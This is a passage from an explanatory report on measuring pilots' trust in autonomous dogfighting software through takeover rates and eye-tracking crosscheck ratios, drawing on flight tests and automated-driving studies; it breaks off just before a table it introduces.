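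According to Javorsek, car makers could reach the market only if their vehicles performed well and people trusted them to do so. Miles per disengagement combined performance and trust in a single number. Because a human supervised every test vehicle and could take over, companies could drive large distances before the software was finished and release new features gradually. Waymo, one of 36 companies then testing in California, had driven 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020.

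He thought the Air Force was trying to jump from partial automation to full autonomy with very few flight hours. He wanted it to turn all its crewed aircraft into test aircraft for autonomy. Whole squadrons would begin with features that assist the pilot, such as automatic ground collision avoidance and Death Claw, a system that automates the last stage of aiming the gun. They would build up thousands of hours with a human ready to take over.

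To show how much driving the car companies faced, Javorsek cited Kalra and Paddock's best-known figure, 275 million miles. It comes from the same reasoning as the 30 engagements without a takeover. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If an autonomous fleet were exactly as dangerous, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is no higher than the human one, this chance must fall to 5%:

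*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, assuming nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish whether autonomous cars were safe enough.

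On his slide, Javorsek gives 275 million miles as the distance needed to prove a self-driving vehicle "at least as trustworthy as a human". But that calculation concerns deaths, which are extremely rare, while takeovers are common. If a squadron flew 3,000 hours with one takeover every ten hours, it would have 300 takeovers, enough to estimate the rate to within about 11%. The same 3,000 hours without a serious accident would show only that the accident rate was probably below one per 1,000 hours. If human pilots had two serious accidents per 100,000 hours (an invented figure), showing that the AI was as safe would take 150,000 hours without one. Javorsek's thousands of hours would be plenty to measure the takeover rate, but far too few to demonstrate safety by flight hours alone.

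Car companies liked hours per disengagement because it is a single number, but this is also a weakness when studying trust. The figure may double because the software has improved, because pilots are more willing to leave it alone, or because the squadron has been flying easier missions. A commander deciding whether to buy more of the aircraft may not care which explanation is right, but a researcher needs to know in order to measure trust.

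California has dropped the reporting requirement that made miles per disengagement famous. Companies with testing permits had to report each year how far their cars had driven, how often the autonomous mode had to be disengaged, and why. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. Two companies could therefore disagree about which takeovers safety had required.

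The figures from the last year of reports are hard to compare. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, calculated that Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Nuro 646. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Waymo's 174 disengagements give about 17,000 to 22,000. The difference between the two companies is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the figures do not show whether Zoox had better software, easier routes or a narrower idea of what to report. The figures also exclude driving under commercial permits. Waymo, the only company with such a permit according to the State Assembly's account, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

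The California DMV changed the rules in April 2026. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, it explained that commenters had objected to the old system because it encouraged "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations". *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also from the DMV, lists system failures, vehicles that become stuck and hard braking among the new measures. Companies must still report when a test driver takes over because a system has failed.

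That makes sense for a regulator interested in safety, but a researcher interested in trust needs nearly the opposite. Almost any pilot will take over when the autonomy fails outright, regardless of how much they trusted it. A takeover reveals more about trust when the software is working and could have carried on, and California no longer collects data on takeovers of that kind.

### When a takeover is not a sign of distrust

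Wang and colleagues use a model in which a person intervenes when their trust falls below a threshold that changes with the situation. The threshold rises during take-off, when the aircraft is fast and close to the ground, and is highest during landing. In this model, a takeover shows only that the pilot's trust was below the threshold at that moment. The threshold may have risen while the pilot's trust in the software stayed the same.

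Wang and colleagues' plainest example is taxiing. The risk was low and the software did what its designers intended, but it accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would. When taxiing had nothing to do with the day's test, the test pilot sometimes took over out of impatience. They represent this as a brief rise in the threshold. Their curves illustrate the model but do little to test it, because two pilots and three engineers reconstructed their own trust from recordings long after the flights, using the disengagements as clues. The curves are therefore not independent evidence that takeovers follow trust.

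Test pilots also take over because their job is to find out where a system stops working. A pilot might let the autonomy fly into a bad position, take over at the last safe moment, note what went wrong and hand control back to try again. Four takeovers in an hour would make this pilot look deeply distrustful, even though letting the fight run that far required some confidence in the software. Timing may help to identify such pilots, who would tend to take over late and re-engage the autonomy quickly. A pilot who distrusts the system would be more likely to take over early and keep control. Neither pattern is certain, so it would be cleaner to give pilots a separate flight for exploring the limits before the team starts counting takeovers.

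It is not always clear from the log whether a minimum-altitude rule forced a takeover. If the limit is 5,000 feet and the pilot takes over at 5,400 feet in a steep dive, the pilot may have been acting early to obey the rule or may have doubted that the autonomy would pull out. Engineers can replay the fight in simulation to see whether the software would have broken the limit. If not, the pilot was at least mistaken about what the software would do, which is closer to what the test is meant to measure.

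Self-confidence is perhaps the most serious rival explanation, because it affects every voluntary takeover. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray found that operators tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and to work by hand when they trusted themselves more. Suppose two fighter pilots both believe that the software would win a particular fight 70% of the time. The first, an experienced instructor, expects to win it by hand 80% of the time and takes over. The second expects to win only half the time and leaves the software in control. Only the first pilot adds to the takeover count, although both trust the software equally.

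Taylor presents a scheme from Okamura and Yamada that separates three quantities: how likely the automation is to succeed, how likely the user thinks it is to succeed, and how likely the user is to succeed by hand. The third is the user's real ability. During a fight, a pilot's decision to take over presumably depends on the pilot's belief about that ability, which may be a good deal higher than the ability itself. A test would therefore need to measure this belief as a fourth quantity.

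Override counts can depend as much on how the system divides the work as on the person using it. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 people who were not acting as pilots in a simulated patrol aircraft to classify ships along a coast. Some ships were hostile and damaged the aircraft if it came within range. One version of the automated pilot flew a fixed search pattern and left the human to steer around the danger, while the other avoided the hostile ships by itself. Because overriding was part of the job with the first version, a higher count there would not show which version people trusted more. A few participants also kept overriding the pattern because they had strong views about how to search.

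The same experiment shows the opposite problem, in which people fail to take over when they should. With many ships on the screen, the second version occasionally could not find a safe path and flew on into danger, and some participants did not reroute it. Agbeyibor and colleagues treat this as over-reliance, but it might equally have been inattention, since the participants were busy classifying ships and the aircraft gave no warning. In the busy scenarios, 44.4% answered a question about the situation correctly when the aircraft avoided ships by itself, compared with 70.3% when it did not. But the two groups of scenarios used different questions, so part of the gap may be because one question was harder.

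A dogfight leaves even less time. Two jets approaching head-on at 250 metres per second each close a kilometre in two seconds. A pilot who looks up from the mission display at the wrong moment may see the problem and decide to take over, but too late to do so. The log will then show no takeover, just as it would for a pilot who was content to let the AI fly.

Despite these objections, there is some evidence that behaviour can reflect reported trust. In an experiment by Beth Hartzler, a researcher at the defence contractor CAE USA, behaviours that indicated high trust were more common when participants reported high trust at the time. The objections show that a takeover has several possible causes, which a good test can try to separate.

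### Coding causes and matching situations

One remedy is to sort takeovers by cause before calculating the rate. Suppose pilots take over 12 times in 60 engagements: three times to follow a test rule, twice to explore the software's limits, once out of impatience, and six times because they were worried about what the autonomy was doing. The overall rate is 20%, but the rate that bears on trust is 10%. The team should publish both, because the sorting depends on judgement and other researchers may want to classify the takeovers differently. Two people should classify them independently, without knowing which version of the software was flying.

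Coding the reasons pilots give has limits, because pilots may not know exactly why they acted. A pilot who says "I was getting low" could be describing a rule, a worry or a habit from years of flying by hand. Coding also cannot separate trust in the software from self-confidence, because a pilot who says "it was about to lose" is comparing the software with some alternative, probably themselves.

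A better way to control for self-confidence is to have each pilot fly vignettes with the same starting position and mission task, some in which the autonomy flies well and some in which it flies badly. Suppose pilots take over in 3 of 20 fights when it flies well and 11 of 20 when it flies badly. The pilots' skill, preference for their own style of flying and urge to explore are much the same in both sets, so these are unlikely to explain the difference. If the counts were 9 and 11, the situation or the pilots' habits would probably have caused most of the takeovers.

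But even a clear difference shows only that pilots respond to how well the software flies. It does not show how much they trust it overall, because the habits that cancel out of the comparison still affect both counts. To help explain the counts themselves, researchers could ask each pilot before a vignette how likely the autonomy is to win from that position, and how likely the pilot would be to win by hand. If takeovers follow the gap between the two answers more closely than the first answer alone, self-confidence partly explains the takeovers. Having the pilots fly the same vignettes manually would then show whether that confidence was justified.

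Neither remedy works well when a pilot doesn't take over, because there is no event to code. The team can instead look for moments when most pilots took over and one did not, and check what that pilot was doing just before. This helps distinguish a pilot who watched the autonomy go wrong and chose to leave it in control from one who may not have had the chance to choose because they had spent the previous ten seconds looking at the mission display.

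## Computing the crosscheck ratio from a pilot's gaze

Pilots flying in cloud cannot see the horizon, and no single instrument shows everything the aircraft is doing, so they learn to keep their eyes moving around the panel. They call this a crosscheck because they compare the readings. If the attitude indicator shows level flight while the altimeter shows a descent, something is wrong.

A fighter pilot's crosscheck also includes the sky, the radar and other aircraft. When software is flying the aircraft in a fight, the pilot looks up from the mission task to see where the adversary is and how the autonomy is responding, then returns to the task. The crosscheck ratio measures this habit. A high ratio may be a sign of low trust, though much of the research on this idea concerns drivers rather than pilots.

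### Gaze regions

An eye tracker records where the eyes are pointing many times a second. Before researchers can use those samples, they have to divide what the pilot can see into gaze regions and decide which of them count as watching the autonomy. A test of dogfighting software might use these:

| Gaze region | Counts as |
|---|---|
| The adversary and the sky | Monitoring |
| Altitude, speed and attitude instruments | Monitoring |
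| Any display of what the autonomy is about to do | Monitoring |
| The mission display | Mission task |
| Fuel gauges and radio panel | Other |

Counting looks at the flight instruments as monitoring is debatable, but a ratio that left them out would miss a pilot checking on the autonomy by reading the altimeter during a steep dive. In the version that Javorsek described to Aerospace Testing International, pilots check on the autonomy by looking out of the window. Some helmets avoid the problem by projecting the altitude and speed onto the visor. An eye tracker can't easily separate reading those figures from looking at the sky behind them, but both count as monitoring.

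The mission display stays in one place in the cockpit, while the adversary moves all over the sky. A tracker mounted on the helmet gives the direction of the eyes relative to the helmet, so researchers also need a head tracker to know which way the helmet was facing. That is enough to identify a look at the mission display. To identify a look at the adversary, they also need the attitude of the pilot's aircraft and the positions of both aircraft. If *u* is the direction of gaze and *v* is the direction from the pilot to the adversary, each written as a vector of length one, the angle between them is:

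θ = arccos(*u* · *v*)

The researchers can then count the sample as a look at the adversary if θ is below some limit, such as 10 degrees. A simpler option is to treat everything outside the canopy as one region. This would count a look at the scenery as monitoring, but it needs less data and tolerates larger errors. If the drones in the mission task exist only in simulation, the pilot has little else to look at outside.

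Gaze regions are fairly large compared with the errors of a properly working eye tracker. From 70 centimetres away, a display 30 centimetres wide fills about 24 degrees of the pilot's view, and an error of 5 degrees moves the apparent point of gaze by about 6 centimetres. An error of that size would often cause a pilot selecting symbols by eye movement to pick the wrong one, but it affects the crosscheck ratio only when the pilot is looking near the edge of a region.

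### Sorting the samples and handling gaps

A tracker that takes 60 samples a second produces 3,600 in a one-minute engagement. Software can assign each sample to a region, but it should not count every sample as a look, because the eyes move in quick jumps and take in little on the way. A jump from the mission display to the sky may put two or three samples on the altimeter without the pilot reading it. One remedy is to count a look only if the gaze stays in a region for at least a tenth of a second, or six samples.

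Blinks interrupt the record even when the equipment works. Fifteen blinks a minute, each lasting a fifth of a second, would remove three seconds of data from each minute. If the pilot was looking at the mission display just before and just after a blink, the researchers can reasonably assume that the pilot was looking at it throughout. They should not assume this for a gap of two seconds, which is long enough for the pilot to look up at the adversary and down again. Gaps this long should stay in the record as lost time.

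Those longer gaps rarely occur at random. A pilot looking over one shoulder may turn the eyes so far that the camera loses the pupil. Direct sunlight can swamp the camera, and a hard turn can pull the helmet out of position. These losses are more likely when the pilot is looking outside or the fight is getting difficult, so the pilot was probably monitoring more during the gaps than in the remaining samples. A test team should therefore report how much data it lost in each vignette, because an average for the whole test could hide the tracker's failures in the violent ones.

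Some errors, such as those from inaccurate calibration, leave no gap in the gaze data. *Interaction-based Implicit Calibration of Eye-Tracking*, a paper on eye tracking in cockpits, explains that trackers normally need calibration, in which the user looks at a series of known points while the device records the eyes. Head movements, blinking or a change in the user's position can then make the calibration inaccurate. The paper's method instead uses the pilot's ordinary interactions with the display. A pilot who touches a button on a screen is probably looking at it, so each touch gives another known point. A team that calibrates in the usual way could also use these touches after the flight to find out when the tracker began to drift.

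### Two possible formulas

Highland and colleagues' abstract does not give the formula for the crosscheck ratio. Neither does Corridor Business Journal's account of the DARPA briefing by Highland and Tom Schnell, who directs the Iowa laboratory. Two reconstructed formulas fit the measure's name and Javorsek's description, but the study may have used a different one.

Let *M* be the time the pilot spends monitoring the autonomy, *T* the time on the mission task, and *O* the time on anything else that the tracker could classify. The first formula compares monitoring with the mission task:

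monitoring relative to mission work = *M* / *T*

The second gives monitoring as a share of all classified time:

monitoring share = *M* / (*M* + *T* + *O*)

Suppose an engagement lasts 60 seconds. The pilot watches the aircraft and the adversary for 15 seconds and works on the mission task for 40, and the tracker loses the pilot's gaze for the remaining 5. The first formula gives 15/40, or 0.375. The second gives 15/55, or about 0.27. Both numbers are equally correct, but a reader who does not know which formula a team used could mistake the difference for a difference between pilots.

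The formulas can also rank pilots differently. Suppose a second pilot spends 12 seconds monitoring, 24 on the mission task and 24 on the fuel gauges and radio panel, with no lost data. This pilot appears to check on the autonomy more than the first pilot under the first formula, which gives 0.5, but less under the second, which gives 0.2. Javorsek's description is closer to the first formula, which is also better for studying how pilots divide their time between two jobs. The second formula measures more directly how much of the fight the pilot watched.

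The 5 lost seconds in the original example make a considerable difference, depending on where the pilot was looking:

| Assumption about the lost 5 seconds | *M* / *T* | Monitoring share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| All were glances outside | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| All were on the mission task | 0.33 | 0.25 |

If the pilot was looking outside the whole time, the first formula understated the true ratio by a quarter. This could hide the effect the researchers were looking for. If the same pilot flew an easy vignette, watching the autonomy for 15 seconds and working for 40, the ratio would again be 0.375. The two results would be identical even though the pilot watched the autonomy more in the harder vignette, because the tracker lost the extra looks. Publishing the highest and lowest possible values alongside the main figure would at least show that the comparison is uncertain.

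Assigning gaze samples to the wrong region can distort the ratio more than losing them. Suppose the helmet slips and the tracker places 4 of the 40 seconds of mission work outside the cockpit. *M* rises to 19 seconds and *T* falls to 36, so the first formula gives 0.53 instead of 0.375. The error is large because each misplaced second adds to the monitoring time and subtracts from the mission time. An analyst who checks only for lost data will not notice the error, because no samples are missing.

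### Choosing the time window

The calculation should stop if the pilot takes over, because someone flying a dogfight by hand has to look at the adversary, and those looks aren't checks on the autonomy. Suppose a pilot monitors for 10 seconds, works for 30, then takes over and watches the adversary for the last 20 seconds of the minute. The first formula gives 0.33 up to the takeover but 1.0 over the full minute.

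A single ratio for a whole engagement is the easiest to interpret, but it hides changes during the fight. Researchers can follow those changes as they happen by recalculating the ratio over a moving window, such as the last 10 seconds. The pilot may look up only once or twice in that time, so the ratio will fluctuate sharply. If the pilot watches the fight for all 10 seconds, the first formula divides by zero. The second gives 1, so it is more practical for real-time use.

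A longer window gives a steadier result but responds more slowly. If a pilot who normally spends 27% of the time monitoring becomes alarmed and stares at the adversary for 5 seconds, the monitoring share rises to about 64% with a 10-second window, but only to about 39% with a 30-second one. In a dogfight, the situation can change completely in 5 seconds, so a window that suits a report written after landing may be too slow for a display meant to respond to the pilot's trust.

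Researchers who divide an engagement into windows need to add up the seconds across all windows before computing the ratio. Averaging the windows' ratios instead gives extra weight to periods in which the pilot did little mission work. In the original example, suppose the pilot monitored for 5 seconds and worked for 25 in the first half of the fight, then monitored for 10 and worked for 15 in the second half, when the tracker lost 5 seconds. The first formula gives 0.20 for the first half and 0.67 for the second, an average of 0.43, but the ratio for the whole engagement is still 0.375.

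Even a correct total doesn't show how the pilot spread out the looks. Fifteen one-second glances and one 15-second stare produce the same ratio, although the pilot who stares once may leave the autonomy unwatched for 40 seconds at a stretch. The team can use the same samples to record the number of looks and the longest interval between them.

### Eye tracking under g and in sunlight

Computing the ratio depends on an eye tracker that works in a turning jet, and the Iowa laboratory had reason to doubt that its own would. *The Customer Is Always Right* (Highland, Harp and colleagues, 2021), a study with a different purpose, tested whether fighter crews could control a large cockpit display by looking at it. Five Air Force aircrew, each with at least 1,000 hours in fighters, sat in the back of an L-29. They selected symbols and typed text in level flight and in progressively harder manoeuvres,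 including 2 g and 3.5 g turns that the safety pilot flew.

The eye tracker had two infrared cameras on the helmet visor, just in front of and slightly below the eyes, and a third camera on the oxygen mask that filmed the scene ahead. It felt effortless to use at first, but then rapidly changing light altered the size of the pilots' pupils, and the g-forces made the tracker slip. It was useless for selecting a particular symbol at higher g, and its accuracy was unsatisfactory in the other manoeuvres too.

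A small slip of the helmet matters because the cameras are so close to the eye. The pupil is about a centimetre in front of the eye's centre of rotation, so if a tracker uses only the pupil's position in the image, a one-millimetre slip can produce the same change as an eye rotation of nearly 6 degrees. Many trackers reduce this error by also measuring the reflection of an infrared light on the eye, but they still need a clear view of the pupil.

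Eye tracking may still work for the crosscheck ratio despite the L-29 results, because the ratio requires much less precision. A tracker too imprecise to show which of two neighbouring symbols the pilot is looking at may still show whether the pilot is looking at the display or the sky. The more serious concern is that 3.5 g is modest for a dogfight. The L-29 itself can reach 7.5 g, and the experiment does not show how much worse the slipping would be at that level.

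The same crews also tried a substitute called Rhino Pointing, which uses the direction of the head. It is named after an imaginary horn that extends from the pilot's head to the display. Coils in the rear cockpit generate a magnetic field, and a small receiver on the helmet measures it to determine the helmet's position and orientation. The system uses no cameras, so sunlight and pupil size don't affect it. Selecting symbols with it was about as quick as with eye tracking in most manoeuvres and far quicker at 3.5 g. It was typically only about a centimetre less accurate than the conventional controls, but pilots reported neck strain when they had to point at the edge of the display.

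The earlier *Speed and Accuracy of Head- and Eye-Based Aiming Systems* found nearly the opposite. Increasing g only slightly affected how quickly and accurately people aimed with their eyes, but it made aiming with the head slower and less accurate. Head-aiming was still more accurate overall. Some of the disagreement may arise because the researchers recorded the eye images and analysed them afterwards, whereas the L-29 crews needed a tracker that worked immediately. If so, a test team that can wait until after the flight to compute the ratio may be able to recover data that a real-time system would lose.

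The two experiments also point to different weaknesses. Under g, people can still move their eyes easily, but equipment on the helmet may slip. Moving the head takes more effort, so a pilot may glance up at the adversary without raising the helmet, and a head tracker would record that glance as mission work. If 5 of the 15 seconds of monitoring in the original example were such glances, head tracking would give 10 seconds of monitoring and 45 of mission work, a ratio of 0.22 instead of 0.375. The error would be smaller when the adversary was behind the wing, because the pilot would have to turn their head to see it.

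It therefore makes sense to record with both an eye tracker and a head tracker, as Smith and Schnell did in their later flights. Researchers can use the eye tracker when it works and the head tracker to fill the longer gaps. For example, if the helmet faced the adversary throughout the 5 lost seconds, they can reasonably count those seconds as monitoring, which raises the first ratio to 0.50. They can check this method by seeing how often head direction alone identifies the right region while both trackers are working. That check is less reliable if the eye tracker worked only in gentle flight, since pilots may move their heads differently in a hard turn.

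Rhino Pointing remained in use on the L-29s. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, Test Pilot School students tried it during the same deployment that supported the Have Fortitude trust project. DVIDS describes it as a way to control the aircraft's displays, not as a measure of trust.

### The live-flight study

The main published test of the crosscheck ratio as an indicator of trust is an October 2022 study by Highland and Schnell, with Katharine Woodruff and Gianna Avdic-McIntire of Collins Aerospace. Earlier research had examined trust in automation in simulated ground combat and civil aviation, mostly with questionnaires that researchers analysed afterwards. Highland's team asked whether they could measure objective signs of trust in real time during a dogfight in a real aircraft.

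Nine evaluation pilots flew nine vignettes in which an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft against an adversary. The pilots monitored the agent while doing a mission manager task. There were 81 engagements if every pilot completed every vignette. The researchers recorded eye movements, performance on the mission task and a real-time estimate of mental workload, which the laboratory's earlier L-29 work had derived from the heartbeat.

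Each of the study's three potential indicators of trust (disengagement, the crosscheck ratio and workload) can help in interpreting the others. A pilot who rarely looks up may be comfortable with the autonomy if their workload is low, but may be too busy to check on it if their workload is very high. Takeovers are clear events but may be too rare to track changes in trust from minute to minute, whereas gaze and workload change continuously.

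The researchers compared the indicators with traditional trust questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires validated the indicators. Their abstract does not report how closely the two agreed, the pilots' crosscheck ratios or the number of takeovers. The strength of the agreement matters in such a small study. With one average ratio and one trust score for each of nine pilots, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.93, so the relationship could be negligible or very close.

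Comparing each pilot's vignettes with one another would make better use of the data, because it would remove lasting differences between pilots, such as how much they habitually look outside. But the difficulty of the fight could still affect both measures. A dangerous opponent gives pilots more reason to look up, and may also lead them to rate the autonomy lower. Lyons, Highland and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* that the opponent's difficulty influenced how appropriate pilots considered an agent's behaviour. Six Test Pilot School students took part in dogfights in which a human pilot followed the agent's directions against opponents at three levels of difficulty. The agreement between gaze and questionnaires would be more convincing if it also held among vignettes of equal difficulty.

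Highland and colleagues' study appeared two months before ACE's software first flew the X-62A, so a safety pilot probably moved the controls, as in the laboratory's other L-29 flights. If the evaluation pilots knew this, they may have watched less closely than if real software had been flying.

The participants were also unusual because they were test pilots, whose job involves watching unfamiliar aircraft critically. The Air Force Test Pilot School supplied them and funded the research. Squadron pilots might check on the same software less often, so the test pilots' ratios may not be typical of other pilots.

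Highland and colleagues acknowledge that future work still has to determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. Two pilots might each have a ratio of 0.1, one in a fight that the autonomy wins easily and the other in a fight that it is about to lose. The first has probably used the time well, while the second may be about to be shot down without having noticed the danger.

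## Whether looking less means trusting more

The crosscheck ratio is evidence of trust only if pilots who trust the autonomy look at it less than pilots who do not. This is plausible, because looking up takes time away from the mission task and is worthwhile only if something may have gone wrong since the last look and the pilot could do something about it. A pilot who trusts the software thinks trouble is less likely, so has less reason to look.

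It is hard to infer high trust from few looks, because how often a pilot looks up also depends on how much the pilot could do about a problem and how much the interruption would hurt the mission. Kohn and colleagues describe the usual rule that longer or more frequent looks at the automation's work indicate less trust. They add that a look counts only when trust in the automation is relevant at that moment, which an eye tracker cannot determine.

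### Evidence from automated driving

Much of the research on gaze and trust concerns people who do something else while their car drives itself. In 2016, Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues studied 35 people in a driving simulator who did a visually demanding task while the car drove. Those who reported more trust tended to check on the car less often. Hergeth's team argued that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than many other behaviours.

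Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, also found that people who reported more trust watched the road less and paid more attention to a secondary task. Their skin also conducted electricity less well, a sign of lower arousal. Gaze and skin conductance together predicted reported trust better than either did alone. This is good evidence that the measures are related, but calm people may report more trust, sweat less and watch the road less whatever the car does.

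Whether looking more means trusting more or less also depends on where people look. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), which had 34 participants, higher trust went with more and longer looks at the displays inside the vehicle. A team that counted every look at a display as monitoring would have read those looks as distrust. The same could happen in a cockpit if pilots who like the autonomy enjoy reading a display of its plans.

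A stronger test is to change how the automation behaves and see whether gaze changes too. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people each make five 25-minute drives in a simulator, with a tablet offering quizzes and videos. For 22 people, the car handled everything until a failure near the end of the last drive. For the other 23, it also reached a limit five times in every drive and gave them four seconds' warning to take over.

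The drivers who met these limits trusted the car less, averaging 3.21 on a five-point scale compared with 3.54 in the other group. Yet both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, so the difference in trust did not show up in that figure. The drivers who met limits did look more at the instrument cluster, which showed whether the automation was on.

Nkusi and colleagues suspect that the car's attention monitor kept the total steady. It warned drivers who looked away for 5 seconds at a stretch, or for 10 seconds out of any 30. But drivers who look away 20% of the time do so for only about 6 seconds in 30, so on average they could have looked away somewhat more without a warning. The comparison is also weakened by timing and by a difference that existed from the start. The two groups took part several months apart, and the group that would encounter limits already reported lower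 trust before its first drive, so some of the difference in trust cannot have come from the limits.

### When people look less and trust less

There is less evidence from aviation. *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*, a 2021 review, found only one aviation study that had used eye tracking to examine trust. In that study, a cyberattack weakened airline pilots' trust but also increased their workload, so either could have caused a change in gaze.

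Sato's (2020) thesis, *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, analyses data from 34 participants who did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, moved fuel between tanks, and watched four engine gauges with the help of an alarm, a red warning light on the screen. The alarm came on 40 times in each 20-minute session, and 12 of those warnings were false. Sato varied the workload by making the target drift more often in one session than in the other, but kept the alarm equally reliable in both.

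When the joystick task was harder, participants looked at it 46% of the time, up from 32%, and at the gauges 11% of the time, down from 13%. Their average rating of the alarm's performance also fell, from 44.2 to 41.6, whereas it should have risen if looking less meant trusting more. Sato suggests that participants saw too little of the alarm's behaviour to form an accurate idea of it. If so, looking less lowered their trust, whereas the crosscheck ratio is based on the assumption that trust affects where people look.

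The fall in trust was small, and a second questionnaire showed no clear change. Instructions affected gaze more than the harder task did. Sato told half the participants to prioritize the joystick task, and they spent 10% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 14% for the other half. The two groups' trust in the alarm did not reliably differ. A squadron that briefed its pilots to prioritize the drones could lower their crosscheck ratios in the same way, without changing what they thought of the autonomy.

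The usual inference may still hold in some cases. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who rated the automation's performance more highly looked at it less. It found no such link for trust based on how the automation works or why its designers built it. So even where the inference holds, gaze may reflect only a belief that the system does its job well.

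Both findings can be true at once, as these invented figures for two pilots show:

| | Light mission task | Heavy mission task |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot's monitoring share | 20% | 10% |
| First pilot's trust, out of 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Second pilot's monitoring share | 40% | 30% |
| Second pilot's trust, out of 100 | 50 | 40 |

With either mission task, the pilot who looks less trusts more. But each pilot looks less and trusts less when the task becomes heavier. A researcher who used looking to compare the two pilots in the same vignette would rank their trust correctly, but a cockpit system that used it to follow one pilot through an increasingly busy fight would show trust rising while it was falling.

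### Why a trusting pilot might look up

A pilot may look outside to do the mission task better. For example, a pilot directing drones needs to know where their own aircraft is heading and whether it is about to cross a drone's path. This knowledge is part of situation awareness, the pilot's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next.

Such looks are hard to distinguish from signs of distrust. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on four computer tasks that software could take over. They scored time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of low trust, and frequent returns to the joystick and fuel tasks as a sign of good situation awareness. An aviator who kept glancing back at the fuel tanks while the software managed them could therefore score lower on trust and higher on awareness. Both interpretations are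 reasonable, and the gaze record alone cannot show which is right.

The adversary may also attract attention in its own right. Sato describes a model by Christopher Wickens and colleagues that predicts when people will switch from one task to another. In its revised form, a task's attractiveness depends on how interesting it is, how much it stands out and how difficult it is. The model does not include trust. A fighter turning hard is more interesting than a list of drones, and most fighter pilots would probably watch it even if they were sure of winning, with a further reason to look if it was dangerous.

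Fighter pilots spend years learning to keep searching the sky, and they are unlikely to stop when software is flying. An experienced pilot may therefore have a higher ratio than a new one, even if both trust the software equally. Habits may also differ between squadrons, so comparing ratios from different units is risky.

Curiosity can raise the ratio, especially on early flights, when the pilot has never seen software dogfight. If the ratio falls over the next few sorties, trust may have grown or the novelty may have worn off. Curiosity can also return at the end of a test. In the group whose car had no limits, Nkusi and colleagues noticed that long looks away from the road seemed to increase over four drives and then decrease on the fifth. They suggest that participants knew it was the last session and expected something unusual to happen. They did not test the change statistically, but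 the possibility is a good reason not to tell pilots which vignette is the last.

A pilot may also look up because of motion sickness. Reading a screen in a turning aircraft can cause nausea because the eyes see a still display while the inner ear senses movement. Looking at the horizon often helps, so hard manoeuvres would raise the ratio by making pilots feel sick. The test team could ask about nausea after each vignette and check whether pilots who felt sick looked outside more. An easy mission task also raises the ratio, because it leaves the pilot time to watch the fight.

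Looking outside also doesn't guarantee that the pilot is checking anything. In a 1980 NASA experiment that Sato recounts, pilots approaching a runway used either ordinary instruments or a head-up display, which projects flight information onto the view ahead. Those with the head-up display took longer to notice an obstruction on the runway, and a few never saw it, although they were facing it. Their time would still have counted as monitoring in a crosscheck ratio.

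### Why a distrustful pilot might look down

A demanding mission task can keep a worried pilot's eyes inside the cockpit. Suppose two drones are about to collide and the pilot has four seconds to redirect them. The pilot may badly want to see what the autonomy is doing, but would lose the drones by looking up. The crosscheck ratio falls because of the task, and researchers can learn this only from the mission record.

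Fatigue can have the same result. Looking over one shoulder in a hard turn takes effort, so a tired pilot may check less often late in a sortie without having become more confident. If every pilot flies the vignettes in the same order, fatigue could produce a steady decline in the ratio that looks just like growing trust.

It is less clear whether pilots look less when they cannot take over and change the outcome. In half of the sessions Vogl and colleagues ran, the software took over tasks and handed them back without asking. In the rest, it only suggested doing so, and the aviators decided. While the fuel task was automated, the aviators looked at it more when they had no choice, spending an average of about 26% of their looking time on it, compared with 13% when they had a choice.

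Vogl and colleagues interpret the extra looking as a sign of lower trust. But their trust questionnaire showed no reliable difference between the two arrangements, and looking time clearly differed on only one of the four tasks, the fuel task. A simpler explanation is that when software can hand back a task at any moment, a sensible person keeps checking whose job it is. A fighter pilot might do the same if the autonomy could disengage without much warning, even if it had flown very well until then.

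The ratio can also be low because it leaves out monitoring that doesn't require a direct look. Sato acknowledges that participants could have watched the gauges with their peripheral vision. A pilot reading the mission display may likewise see the horizon tilt, or may feel the aircraft pull into a turn. The pilot is then checking on the autonomy, but the eye tracker records only mission work.

### Separating trust from the other causes

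The most useful remedy is to vary the automation's reliability and the person's workload separately. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) did this with 96 participants in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. Each participant watched several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable, under both high and low workload. The researchers could therefore compare how much the same person looked at more and less reliable displays at the same workload.

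Suppose a dogfight test crossed the same two factors and produced these monitoring shares:

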